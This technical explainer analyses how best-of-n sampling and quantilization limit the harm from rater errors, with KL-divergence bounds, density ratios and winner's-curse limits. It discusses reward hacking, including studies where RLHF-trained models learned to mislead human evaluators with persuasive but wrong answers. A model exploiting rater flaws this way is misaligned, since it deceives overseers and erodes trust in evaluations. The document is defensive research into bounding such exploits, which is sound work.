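# Limiting selection strength against raters: best-of-n caps and quantilization

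## How raters select outputs, and how their errors get selected too

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a developer can ask it the same question many times and get different answers. In a worked example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a short program draws 16 answers to a prompt, scores each with a second model and returns the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n sampling, with n = 16. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. A larger n makes the pool more likely to contain a strong answer.

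The same review warns that if the scores are flawed, a larger n also makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the flaws. Two remedies limit how much the choice depends on the score. One caps n, the number of answers, and the other, quantilization, picks at random among the top-scoring outputs instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

### The parts of a selection

The base policy is the model that writes the answers, before any selection. Each answer it offers for selection is a candidate. The rater is the person, or the model standing in for a person, that judges the candidates. In the sixteen-answer program, the rater is a reward model, which developers train on people's judgements so that it can score any output. A selection rule uses the scores to choose an answer, and here it keeps the one with the highest score. True quality is what the rater ought to measure, such as whether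 the answer is correct, and the program has no access to it.

Raw scores are hard to compare across reward models, because one model's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from −5 to 5. The score percentile, u, puts them on a common scale by giving the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher than a given output. If 900 of 1,000 base-policy answers score no higher than a certain answer, that answer has u = 0.9. Best-of-n depends only on how outputs rank, so the percentile keeps all the score information it uses.

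Selection changes how often each output appears. The density ratio measures this change by dividing an output's probability after selection by its probability under the base policy. For example, if answers with an invented statistic make up 1% of the base policy's outputs and 5% of the selected outputs, their density ratio is 5.

KL divergence summarizes the whole change in one number. It is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the selected outputs, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). For example, a rule that discards the lower-scoring half of all outputs and keeps the rest in their old proportions doubles the probability of each remaining output, so its KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69 nats, or one bit. For best-of-n, a short formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence from n alone.

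KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one output becomes much more likely. Suppose the base policy produces an output once in a million draws, and a selection rule raises that to once in a thousand while barely changing the rest. The output's density ratio is 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats. KL divergence is therefore the wrong measure to monitor if that output is harmful.

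### Three ways for a rater to be wrong

Some of a rater's error is noise, meaning that another person, or the same person on another day, would have scored the answer differently. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students to judge computer programs, different students' verdicts correlated at only 0.63. Noise isn't biased toward any kind of answer, but picking the highest score out of sixteen favours answers that were overrated by luck, so the winner tends to be worse than its score. This is usually called the winner's curse, a term *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies to best-of-n. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares it to drafting basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but the chosen players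 will predictably be worse than the general trend suggests. The effect grows with the number of candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that when models that control robots had more candidate actions, the top score was more likely to belong to an overrated one. If noise is the only problem, it is fairly easy to correct, since a second independent rating of the winner exposes much of the luck.

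Collecting more ratings does not correct a bias that all the raters share. Wen and colleagues list earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, long or sycophantic (telling the user what the user wants to hear). Model raters have biases too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges and found that they rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation was attached. Of the answers that a model judge had labelled "definitely incorrect", 36 to 39% were accepted once the explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added explanation gave no support. If such a rater chooses among sixteen candidates, answers with explanations will beat answers without them, whether or not they are correct. Steady biases are often hard to notice because they start from something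 sensible. Long answers may well be better on average, since they have room for more. But padding an answer for that reason mistakes a correlation for a cause, much like carrying an umbrella to make it rain, an example from Demski and Garrabrant.

An exploit is an output that scores high because it triggers a rater's error. Some exploits are rare but fool the rater badly. Wen and colleagues show a program that passed only 26.8% of its benchmark's tests but all four tests that a human evaluator had written for it, which left the evaluator 100% confident that it was correct. If a base policy writes something like this once in ten thousand draws, a developer who reads a few hundred outputs will probably never see one, and the rater's average accuracy will look fine. If the search draws enough outputs, one will turn up in the pool, and its score will put it first. Demski and Garrabrant find this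 kind of failure especially worrying because a measure can look sound under weak optimization and then break, with little or no warning, under strong optimization.

### Where the choosing happens

The sixteen-answer program selects an answer at the time of use, and the user sees only the winner. *Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a more careful version on a benchmark of programming tasks. The model made several attempts at each task, the developers discarded any that broke the existing tests, and an internal scoring model picked the best remaining attempt. This method scored 82.0%, compared with 77.2% for single attempts. Because the tests are applied first, an attempt that breaks them cannot win, however highly the scoring model would score it.

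Developers also select when they choose training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as defined in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), they draw several candidates per question, keep the best and train the model to imitate them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, reports drawing four candidates per question and filtering them down to about a million examples. The first filter automatically checked the final answer, which leaves little room for a rater's taste. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead uses a reward model to select from 16 candidates per prompt, with a minimum score, and then repeats the process with the newly trained model. A mistake does more harm at this stage than when it reaches a single user, because the model learns it and the base policy already makes it more often in the next round.

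Reinforcement learning works by many small selections. In GRPO, for example, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the training step compares each answer's score with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Over a long training run, these small selections can add up to much stronger selection than picking the best of sixteen answers once. When the scores come from people, or from a reward model that imitates them, the process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

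In all of these settings, it also matters who sees the candidates. A person comparing answers by hand will look at two, or at most a handful, but a reward model can first screen sixty-four and pass that person the best two. A cap that counts only the candidates the person sees would miss this screening, which is most of the selection. Screening also does little to remove outputs that fool people, because reward models learn from human judgements and pick up their weaknesses. An answer that gets past the model by sounding authoritative has a good chance of getting past the person too.

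Accuracy figures for raters can mislead in a similar way. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested model judges on the work of research agents. The judges were less accurate at picking the one verified piece of work when it was mixed with four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one alternative. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a random guess is right half the time with a pair and at most a fifth of the time with the larger sets. Still, a rater's accuracy with pairs is the wrong figure to use when deciding whether to run best-of-16.

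### Evidence that optimized outputs mislead people

A flawed reward model would matter less if people reliably caught the errors it let through. Wen and colleagues tested whether they do, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. They used reinforcement learning to train the models against stand-ins for human judgement. For reading, they tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one that had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that human evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests.

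People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators on the reading task could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 students on the programming task had ten minutes per program and could run it. In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness barely did.

| Set-up | Change in human approval | Human judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
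|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Carelessness does not explain the rise, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds). When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the rise.

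Researchers dispute how far the result generalizes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that, in the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage. The model being trained saw a version cut so short that, in 86 to 88% of cases, it lacked the information needed to answer. In those cases it could only learn to sound right. When they re-ran the set-up that used the general reward model, with a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the other two set-ups. In the programming task, they found that the training code had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique,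 they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied in that same version that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people short of time cannot check long documents either. They stand by their claim. The critique does seem to rule out using the reading figures to forecast the results of well-run training. The figures still support the narrower claim that when neither the model nor the reward model can tell what is right, selection favors persuasive answers, and people are misled by them even with the passage at hand and three minutes to use it. The programming figures have held up better so far, though nobody has re-run the experiments with the faults fixed.

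All of these results come from reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues did not test best-of-n, which differs because it can only pick from what the base policy already writes, while retraining can teach a model to write things its base policy would almost never produce.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested best-of-n on people. They trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's political opinion. At each turn of a conversation, it chose the best of 12 replies, and the person saw only that one. With two open models, selection moved opinions 2.32 percentage points further than the same models did without it, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The score measured persuasion, so this was not a test of raters' mistakes, but accuracy fell even though nobody had selected against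 it and there were only 12 candidates per turn. With closed commercial models, choosing among 12 or 20 replies raised persuasion by an average of only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose between.

### Selecting less strongly

Developers can build better raters, or they can accept that the rater has undiscovered errors and limit how much selection can raise any single output's probability relative to the base policy (its density ratio). Demski and Garrabrant describe the aim as "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much". If an exploit is rare under the base policy and its density ratio is capped at a modest figure, it stays fairly rare after selection, even if the developer doesn't know what it looks like. The protection depends on the base policy, since an output that was already common stays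 common. The limit should help most against rare exploits. It only slows the effect of a steady bias, and for noise a second rating usually makes more sense. Excellent answers are often rare too, and the same cap limits how much selection can favor them.

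## What best-of-n does to the output distribution, and its KL cost

Best-of-n depends only on how a rater ranks outputs, so a derivation in score percentiles applies to every rater. Suppose first that no two outputs share a score and that each output has very low probability. The score percentile of one draw from the base policy is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The winner's percentile is at most u only when every candidate's percentile is at most u. Each candidate meets this condition with probability u, and the n draws are independent, so the winner meets it with probability uⁿ. With 16 candidates, the chance that the winner comes from the lower-scoring half of the base policy's outputs is 0.5¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000.

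The winner's density at percentile u is the slope of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form. The base policy's density is 1 at every percentile, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the winner's density to the base policy's. For n = 16, the ratio is 16 at the top, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 at the median. Best-of-16 therefore makes outputs above about the 83rd percentile more common and the rest rarer. Since u never exceeds 1, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, and the bound on harm from rater errors uses this limit.

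The output that best-of-n selects has a mean percentile of n/(n+1) among the base policy's outputs, as ranked by the rater. If we draw n + 1 outputs from the base policy and set one aside at random, then by symmetry the one set aside has the highest score with probability 1/(n+1). The best of the other n therefore beats it with probability n/(n+1), which researchers call the win rate. This equals the mean percentile because an output's percentile is its chance of beating a fresh draw from the base policy. The same rater both selects the output and judges the comparison, so a high win rate does not show that true quality rose.

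The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n−1)·ln u over the selected outputs. For a single draw, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The selected output has the smallest −ln u of the n candidates, and the minimum of n independent draws from that distribution has mean 1/n. The average of ln u over the selected outputs is therefore −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

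| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's mean percentile | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 16 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each doubling of the candidates adds a little under ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so reaching a large KL divergence takes a very large number of candidates. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (Hilton and Gao, 2022) gives a figure of around 60,000 candidates for 10 nats. The highest density ratio, by contrast, doubles each time n does. Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 adds less than 3 nats and raises the winner's mean percentile by 1.4 points, but the maximum factor by which selection can multiply the probability of a rare exploit rises almost sixteenfold.

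### The formula is an upper bound

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists ten best-of-n policies for summarizing Reddit posts and uses the formula to compute the KL divergence of each, giving 1.2 nats for 8 candidates and 5.2 for 512. Hilton and Gao later called the formula the "exact answer", provided the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a probability above zero. A language model never strictly meets that condition, because it builds its outputs from a finite vocabulary and each output it can produce has a probability above zero.

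In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that ln n − (n−1)/n is an upper bound on the true KL divergence, and they listed six earlier works that had treated it as an equality. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and a rater that prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n candidates are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The better output can at most double in probability, from one half to one, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 for any n. The table shows this example worked through, along with the estimate that Beirami and colleagues propose in place of the formula.

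| Candidates (n) | Formula (nats) | Proposed estimate (nats) | True KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.499 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 3.174 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The formula fails here because one output covers a range of percentiles. The better output covers percentiles 0.5 to 1, and best-of-n shifts probability toward the top of that range, but the user receives the same output wherever in it the draw fell. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a second proof using the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Converting percentiles into outputs is a processing step, so the outputs' KL divergence cannot exceed that of the percentiles. The two are equal when each percentile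 corresponds to its own output. Mroueh's proof also allows several outputs to share a score, which Beirami and colleagues had ruled out by assumption.

The formula's error depends on how often candidates repeat. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws from the base policy are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error for 16 candidates is below 0.0005 nats. Exact repeats are so rare in replies of several sentences that the formula is almost exact, so Gui and colleagues treat it as an equality. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested the language model Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high once n reached about 20. The error can grow without limit because the formula keeps increasing with n, while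 the true value levels off once the top-scoring output is nearly always selected.

Their estimate needs one extra number, the probability ε that the base policy gives to the selected output. The chance that n draws all miss that output is (1−ε)ⁿ; call it m. The estimate is then

m·(ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n) + (1−m)·ln((1−m)/ε).

For a very unlikely output, m is close to 1 and the expression reduces to the old formula. If the output is likely enough to appear in nearly every pool, m is close to 0 and the expression is about ln(1/ε), the most that selection can add to that output's log probability. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true value, which is unproven but held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. The estimate can be noisy because ε may vary widely from one selection to the next.

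Repeated outputs lower the win rate too, so n/(n+1) is also an upper bound. In the two-output example, the win rate cannot exceed 75%, because half of all comparisons are ties and each tie counts as half a win.

Coarse scores have a similar effect even when every output is different. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives the density ratio for best-of-n with random tie-breaking. If F is the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher than a given output and G is the share that score strictly lower, the ratio is (Fⁿ − Gⁿ)/(F − G). Suppose a model rater gives whole marks out of ten and a tenth of all outputs get full marks. With 16 candidates, each of those outputs becomes 8.1 times as likely, instead of up to 16 times. Because the rater cannot separate these top outputs, the ratio stays below 10 and the KL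 divergence below ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for any number of candidates.

These errors are all safe for a developer setting a cap, because the true KL divergence is never above the figure in the first table. But they do affect comparisons between methods. If a graph of score against KL divergence uses the formula for best-of-n, it overstates best-of-n's KL divergence and makes the method look slightly worse than it is.

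### Other measures of the same shift

Mroueh derived upper bounds for best-of-n on KL divergence and the other common measures of difference between distributions, each of which emphasizes a different part of the change. Total variation is the share of probability that selection moves from some outputs to others, and for 16 candidates it is at most 0.78. The chi-squared bound implies that the density ratio, averaged over the selected outputs, is at most n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. For 16 candidates, that limit is 8.3. Exponentiating the KL divergence of 1.84 nats gives only 6.3, because averaging logarithms gives less weight to the largest ratios.

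KL divergence in the opposite direction averages over the base policy's outputs instead of the selected ones, so it measures how thoroughly selection removes outputs the base policy would produce. It is at most n − 1 − ln n, which is 12 nats for 16 candidates and 992 for 1,000. Best-of-n almost eliminates the lowest-rated outputs, while the increase in probability for the highest-rated ones is modest by comparison.

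The Rényi divergences have a parameter α that sets how heavily large density ratios count. At α = 1, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. For 16 candidates, the bound is 1.84 nats at α = 1 and 2.11 at α = 2. As α grows further, the bound approaches ln 16, or 2.77, the logarithm of the highest density ratio. Large values of α are more relevant to rare exploits.

### Nearly the best score for the KL spent

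Mroueh also proved that if the base policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL). When the scores follow a bell curve, best-of-n, though simple, achieves most of the gain this limit allows. Best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, against a limit of 1.92 at its KL divergence. With 1,000 candidates, the gain is 3.24 and the limit is 3.44.

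The policy with the highest average score for a given KL divergence gives each output a probability proportional to its base probability times e raised to β times its score. The constant β determines the KL divergence. This exponentially tilted policy is also the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and researchers have compared best-of-n with it in several ways.

Gui and colleagues used the win rate as the objective, which amounts to using the percentile as the score. They found that, for every n, best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the best win rate possible at the same KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where their formulas give 67.6% for the optimal policy and 66.7% for best-of-2, and it shrinks as n grows.

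The evidence is more mixed for raw scores. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proved that best-of-n and the tilted policy converge as outputs get longer, if the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) independently of the ones before it and the score is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In both proofs, n grows exponentially with the length of the output. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer would need e⁵⁰ candidates, about 5 × 10²¹, which is far too many to generate in practice. The convergence is also only in the divergence per token, so the total divergence over a long answer could still be sizeable.

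Numerical checks at realistic n are more informative. Yang and colleagues tested randomly generated base policies and scores. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports similarly small gaps for Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of candidates so that a developer can adjust selection strength more finely than whole-number values of n allow.

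However, a reward model's scores may not be as well behaved as random ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed that, for a single choice among outputs with distinct scores, the two policies coincide exactly only if the scores have a fixed maximum and thin out exponentially below it. This makes the logarithm of the percentile a linear function of the score. A reward model that gives a few outputs extraordinarily high scores is far from meeting this condition.

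These results make best-of-n a sound baseline for raising the rater's score, which is not the same as raising true quality.

### Why equal KL need not mean equal risk

Because KL divergence is an average, policies with the same KL divergence from the base policy can differ widely in their highest density ratio. The table compares best-of-16 with two other policies that also have a divergence of 1.84 nats. One keeps drawing until a candidate scores in the top 16%, a method that Beirami and colleagues analyse under the name rewind-and-repeat. The other, a worst case constructed for the comparison, raises the probability of only one exploit, which the base policy writes once in a million draws, and keeps all other outputs in the same proportions to one another.

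| Policy at 1.84 nats | Mean percentile | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Draw until one lands in the top 16% | 92.0% | 6.3 |
| Best of 16 | 94.1% | 16 |
| Move probability onto a single exploit | 58% | 165,000 |

In the last row, the exploit makes up about one output in six, whereas under best-of-16 it could make up at most 16 in a million. In the first row, the rule with a mean percentile two points lower also has a much lower ceiling. Best-of-n is more efficient in KL terms, but that is a different goal from safety against rare exploits.

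A policy optimized for average score can come close to the worst case in the last row. The tilted policy has the highest average score for 1.84 nats, and because it weights outputs by their raw scores, it approaches that worst case if the exploit scores far enough above the rest. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty optimizes toward such a policy, although it can only reinforce an exploit that turns up during training. Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so it makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, however high the output's score.

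Experiments on trained models show milder versions of the same problem. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Among models with similar win rates, some wrote answers nearly twice as long on average as a model trained to imitate best-of-8, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect the difference in length. They measured win rate with a reward model, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people would have preferred, but it shows that KL divergence can fail to reflect a change any reader would notice.

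The benefit per nat of KL divergence also varies. Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO, one of those pairwise methods, and found that its scores from a separate reward model rose by only about half as much as the ideal tilted policy's would have at the same KL divergence. Hilton and Gao had earlier found that best-of-n got more from a small KL budget than reinforcement learning did, and remarked that "not all nats are equal". Training changes many things about a model besides how often it writes high-scoring answers, and all of these changes add to the KL divergence.

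Developers have to estimate a trained model's KL divergence from a limited sample of outputs, and Gui and colleagues warn that a model trained against such an estimate may learn to exploit its errors. With best-of-n, by contrast, developers know the upper bound on every density ratio as soon as they choose n.

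## How the number of candidates bounds the harm from rater errors

A developer usually does not know which errors the rater makes, but the choice of n still limits the harm those errors can do. The proofs are short enough that a reader can see which errors the limits do not cover.

### Rare exploits

If the base policy writes an exploit with probability p, the chance that none of n candidates is an exploit is (1−p)ⁿ. Best-of-n can return an exploit only if at least one candidate is an exploit, so the chance that it returns one is at most 1−(1−p)ⁿ. This bound never exceeds np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The table uses an exploit that the base policy writes once in 10,000 draws.

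| Candidates (n) | Chance of returning the exploit, at most | Simple limit, np |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 64 | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

The bound holds for any rater, including a person, a reward model, or a saboteur who picks an exploit whenever one appears among the candidates. For the saboteur, the middle column gives the exact probability that an exploit is chosen. p can also be the combined probability of many different exploits. The simple limit np holds even when the candidates resemble one another, as they might if a model wrote them all from one plan, but the sharper formula requires independent draws.

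However, n has to include any outputs that a reward model screens out first. The figures are also per answer, so a service that answers a million questions with best-of-16 could return up to 1,600 of these exploits, compared with about 100 without selection.

If every output does some amount of harm, possibly zero, the winner's harm cannot exceed the total harm of all n candidates, so on average it is at most n times the base policy's average. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit for average true quality. If a rater's scores go wrong only in the top fraction δ of outputs, the fault can change the winner's average quality by at most 1−(1−δ)ⁿ of the full quality range. For a fault in the top 0.1%, that limit is 1.6% of the range with 16 candidates and 63% with 1,000. The fault is hard to detect at small n for the same reason, so good results with 16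 candidates are little evidence about results with 1,000.

### Bits per judgement

A rater affects the outcome only through the judgement it reports. When it picks the best of n candidates, its choice conveys at most log₂ n bits, because there are only n possible answers.

| Judgement | Possible messages | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best of 9 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 4 |
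| Full ranking of 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 |

The number of possible messages also limits harm. If the rater's message were replaced with one picked at random from the M possibilities, it would match the real message with probability 1/M, and whenever it did, everything afterwards would happen as it would have with the real rater. Any bad result is therefore at least 1/M times as likely under random messages as under real ones, so the rater can make it at most M times as likely as random messages would.

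For best-of-16, picking a candidate at random is the same as sampling from the base policy, and M is 16, so this argument proves the np limit a second time. For a full ranking of 9 answers, the factor is 362,880, which is too large to rule out an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000. This worst case assumes that every detail of the ranking affects what happens next. If the developer uses only the top answer, the factor is 9. A developer who trains on many judgements also has to add up their bits.

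In best-of-16, the rater's choice conveys up to 4 bits (2.77 nats), but the resulting policy's KL divergence is at most 2.65 bits (1.84 nats). The two figures differ because the KL divergence reflects only the selected output. The rater's choice within a particular pool also reveals that the other fifteen candidates scored lower, and that information is lost when the developer discards them.

The loss can be calculated exactly. If the winner's score percentile is u, each losing candidate scored below u, which a fresh draw does with probability u, so learning this about one loser gives −ln u nats of information. The average of −ln u over the selected outputs is 1/n, and there are n−1 losers, so the average loss is (n−1)/n nats, which is the term that the KL formula subtracts from ln n.

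Repeated outputs widen the gap between the KL divergence and the number of bits needed to identify a candidate. In the two-output example from Beirami and colleagues, the KL divergence never exceeds one bit, but identifying one of sixteen candidates by number takes four bits.

### How far the winner's score overstates its quality

If scores and true quality are on the same scale, the rater's error is the difference between them. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied the equivalent problem in data analysis. In their example, an analyst computes how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change in 1,000 people and reports the strongest correlation. The correlation tends to be weaker when other researchers repeat the study, an effect called the winner's curse. The reported gene corresponds to the candidate that wins best-of-n.

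Russo and Zou's limit depends on the mutual information I, measured in nats, between the choice of winner and the errors, which is how much the choice reveals about the errors. They proved that if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the selected item's expected error is at most σ√(2I).

A proof can start from the limit that Mroueh used for scores, under which changing the distribution of such a quantity raises its average by at most σ√(2·KL). Learning that a particular candidate won changes the distribution of that candidate's error, so it raises the expected error by at most this amount. Averaging over which candidate wins gives a bound of σ√(2I), because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, and the average KL divergence is at most I.

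A choice among n candidates carries at most ln n nats of information, so I is at most ln n and the winner's expected error is at most σ√(2 ln n). If the errors do not average zero, this bound applies to the winner's expected error minus the base policy's average error. The bound covers systematic biases as well as noise, provided σ describes how the error varies across the base policy's outputs.

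| Candidates (n) | Limit | Expected error if all candidates are equally good | Expected error if half the variance in scores is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67σ | 1.03σ | 0.73σ |
| 16 | 2.35σ | 1.77σ | 1.25σ |
| 64 | 2.88σ | 2.34σ | 1.66σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ | 2.29σ |

The last two columns assume independent, bell-curve errors. If all candidates are equally good, the one with the most favorable error wins, and its expected error approaches the limit as n grows, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses. Real differences in quality make the overstatement smaller. For repeated rounds of AI self-improvement, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula in which the overstatement is proportional to the share of the score variance that comes from error. The last column applies this formula with a share of one half. Russo and Zou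 saw the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 items, all but one of them pure noise. As they raised the true value of the remaining item, chance had less influence on which item won, and the bias shrank.

Ordinary noise is a weak reason to keep n small, because going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the limit on overstatement by only a little over half. The same increase multiplies the np limit for a rare exploit by more than sixty.

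If the candidates are independent draws from one base policy, developers can tighten the limit by replacing ln n with the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base policy, which lowers the figure for 16 candidates from 2.35σ to 1.92σ. They can also pick at random among the top m of n candidates instead of always taking the top one. Russo and Zou showed that this lowers the limit to σ√(2 ln(n/m)), so a random choice among the top 4 of 64 has the same limit as best-of-16.

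### The winner's curse in statistics

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines three kinds of loss associated with the winner's curse in experiments that compare treatments. Suppose the winning candidate scores 9 but is really worth 6, and the best candidate in the pool is worth 7. The selective winner's curse is the winner's score minus its true value, which is 3. The global winner's curse is the winner's score minus the best candidate's true value, which is 2. Regret is what the user loses by not getting the best candidate, which is 1. Regret always equals the selective curse minus the global curse.

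The limit σ√(2 ln n) applies to the selective curse. When the rater's errors are pure noise, the limit also applies to average regret. The highest score in a pool is then, on average, at least as high as the best candidate's true value, so the global curse averages zero or more and average regret cannot exceed the average selective curse.

A second, independent rating of the winner corrects for luck in its score, but it does not recover a better candidate that the first rating passed over. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose and to estimate, had the least bias when the treatments were nearly equal, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed a lot.

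A minimum score can produce the winner's curse even with one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes a system worse by e, measured with bell-curve noise of standard deviation e. A developer who accepts the change only if it appears to help will accept it about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement overstates the change's effect by 1.53e on average. The limit σ√(2 ln n) would be zero for n = 1, but it does not apply here because it assumes that the developer keeps the candidate whatever its score. If the developer keeps trying similar changes until one passes, the rejected attempts also count as candidates, and a 16% acceptance rate means about six attempts for each accepted change.

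### Exploits that are already common

These limits are relative to the base policy, so they offer little protection against a flaw it already produces often. If 30% of its answers are padded and the rater scores padding highly, a pool of four contains a padded answer 76% of the time, and a pool of sixteen does 99.7% of the time. Best-of-16 could return padding almost every time without exceeding any limit. The limit on overstatement doesn't help either, because it starts from the base policy's average error, which already includes any tendency of the rater to overrate nearly everything the base policy writes.

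The same problem arises when the base policy already optimizes for the rater's approval, for example after reinforcement learning like that of Wen and colleagues. A developer who adds best-of-n after such training has to calculate the limit from the trained model's exploit rate. If training has raised that rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the limit for 16 candidates rises from 0.16% to 15%. Even without training against its rater, a capable model might infer what the rater rewards, and an exploit rate measured on older models or other tasks would then be too low.

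### Heavy-tailed error

The limit on overstatement assumes that large errors are very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a limit on KL divergence still protects against the rater's error when that error is heavy-tailed.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that limiting KL divergence from the base policy may not bound the harm from rater errors. If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and beats the target. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence keeps average quality close to the base policy's, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure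 once it becomes a target.

The proof constructs such a policy by raising the share of outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these outputs scores above t, so together they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over these outputs' original probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t increases.

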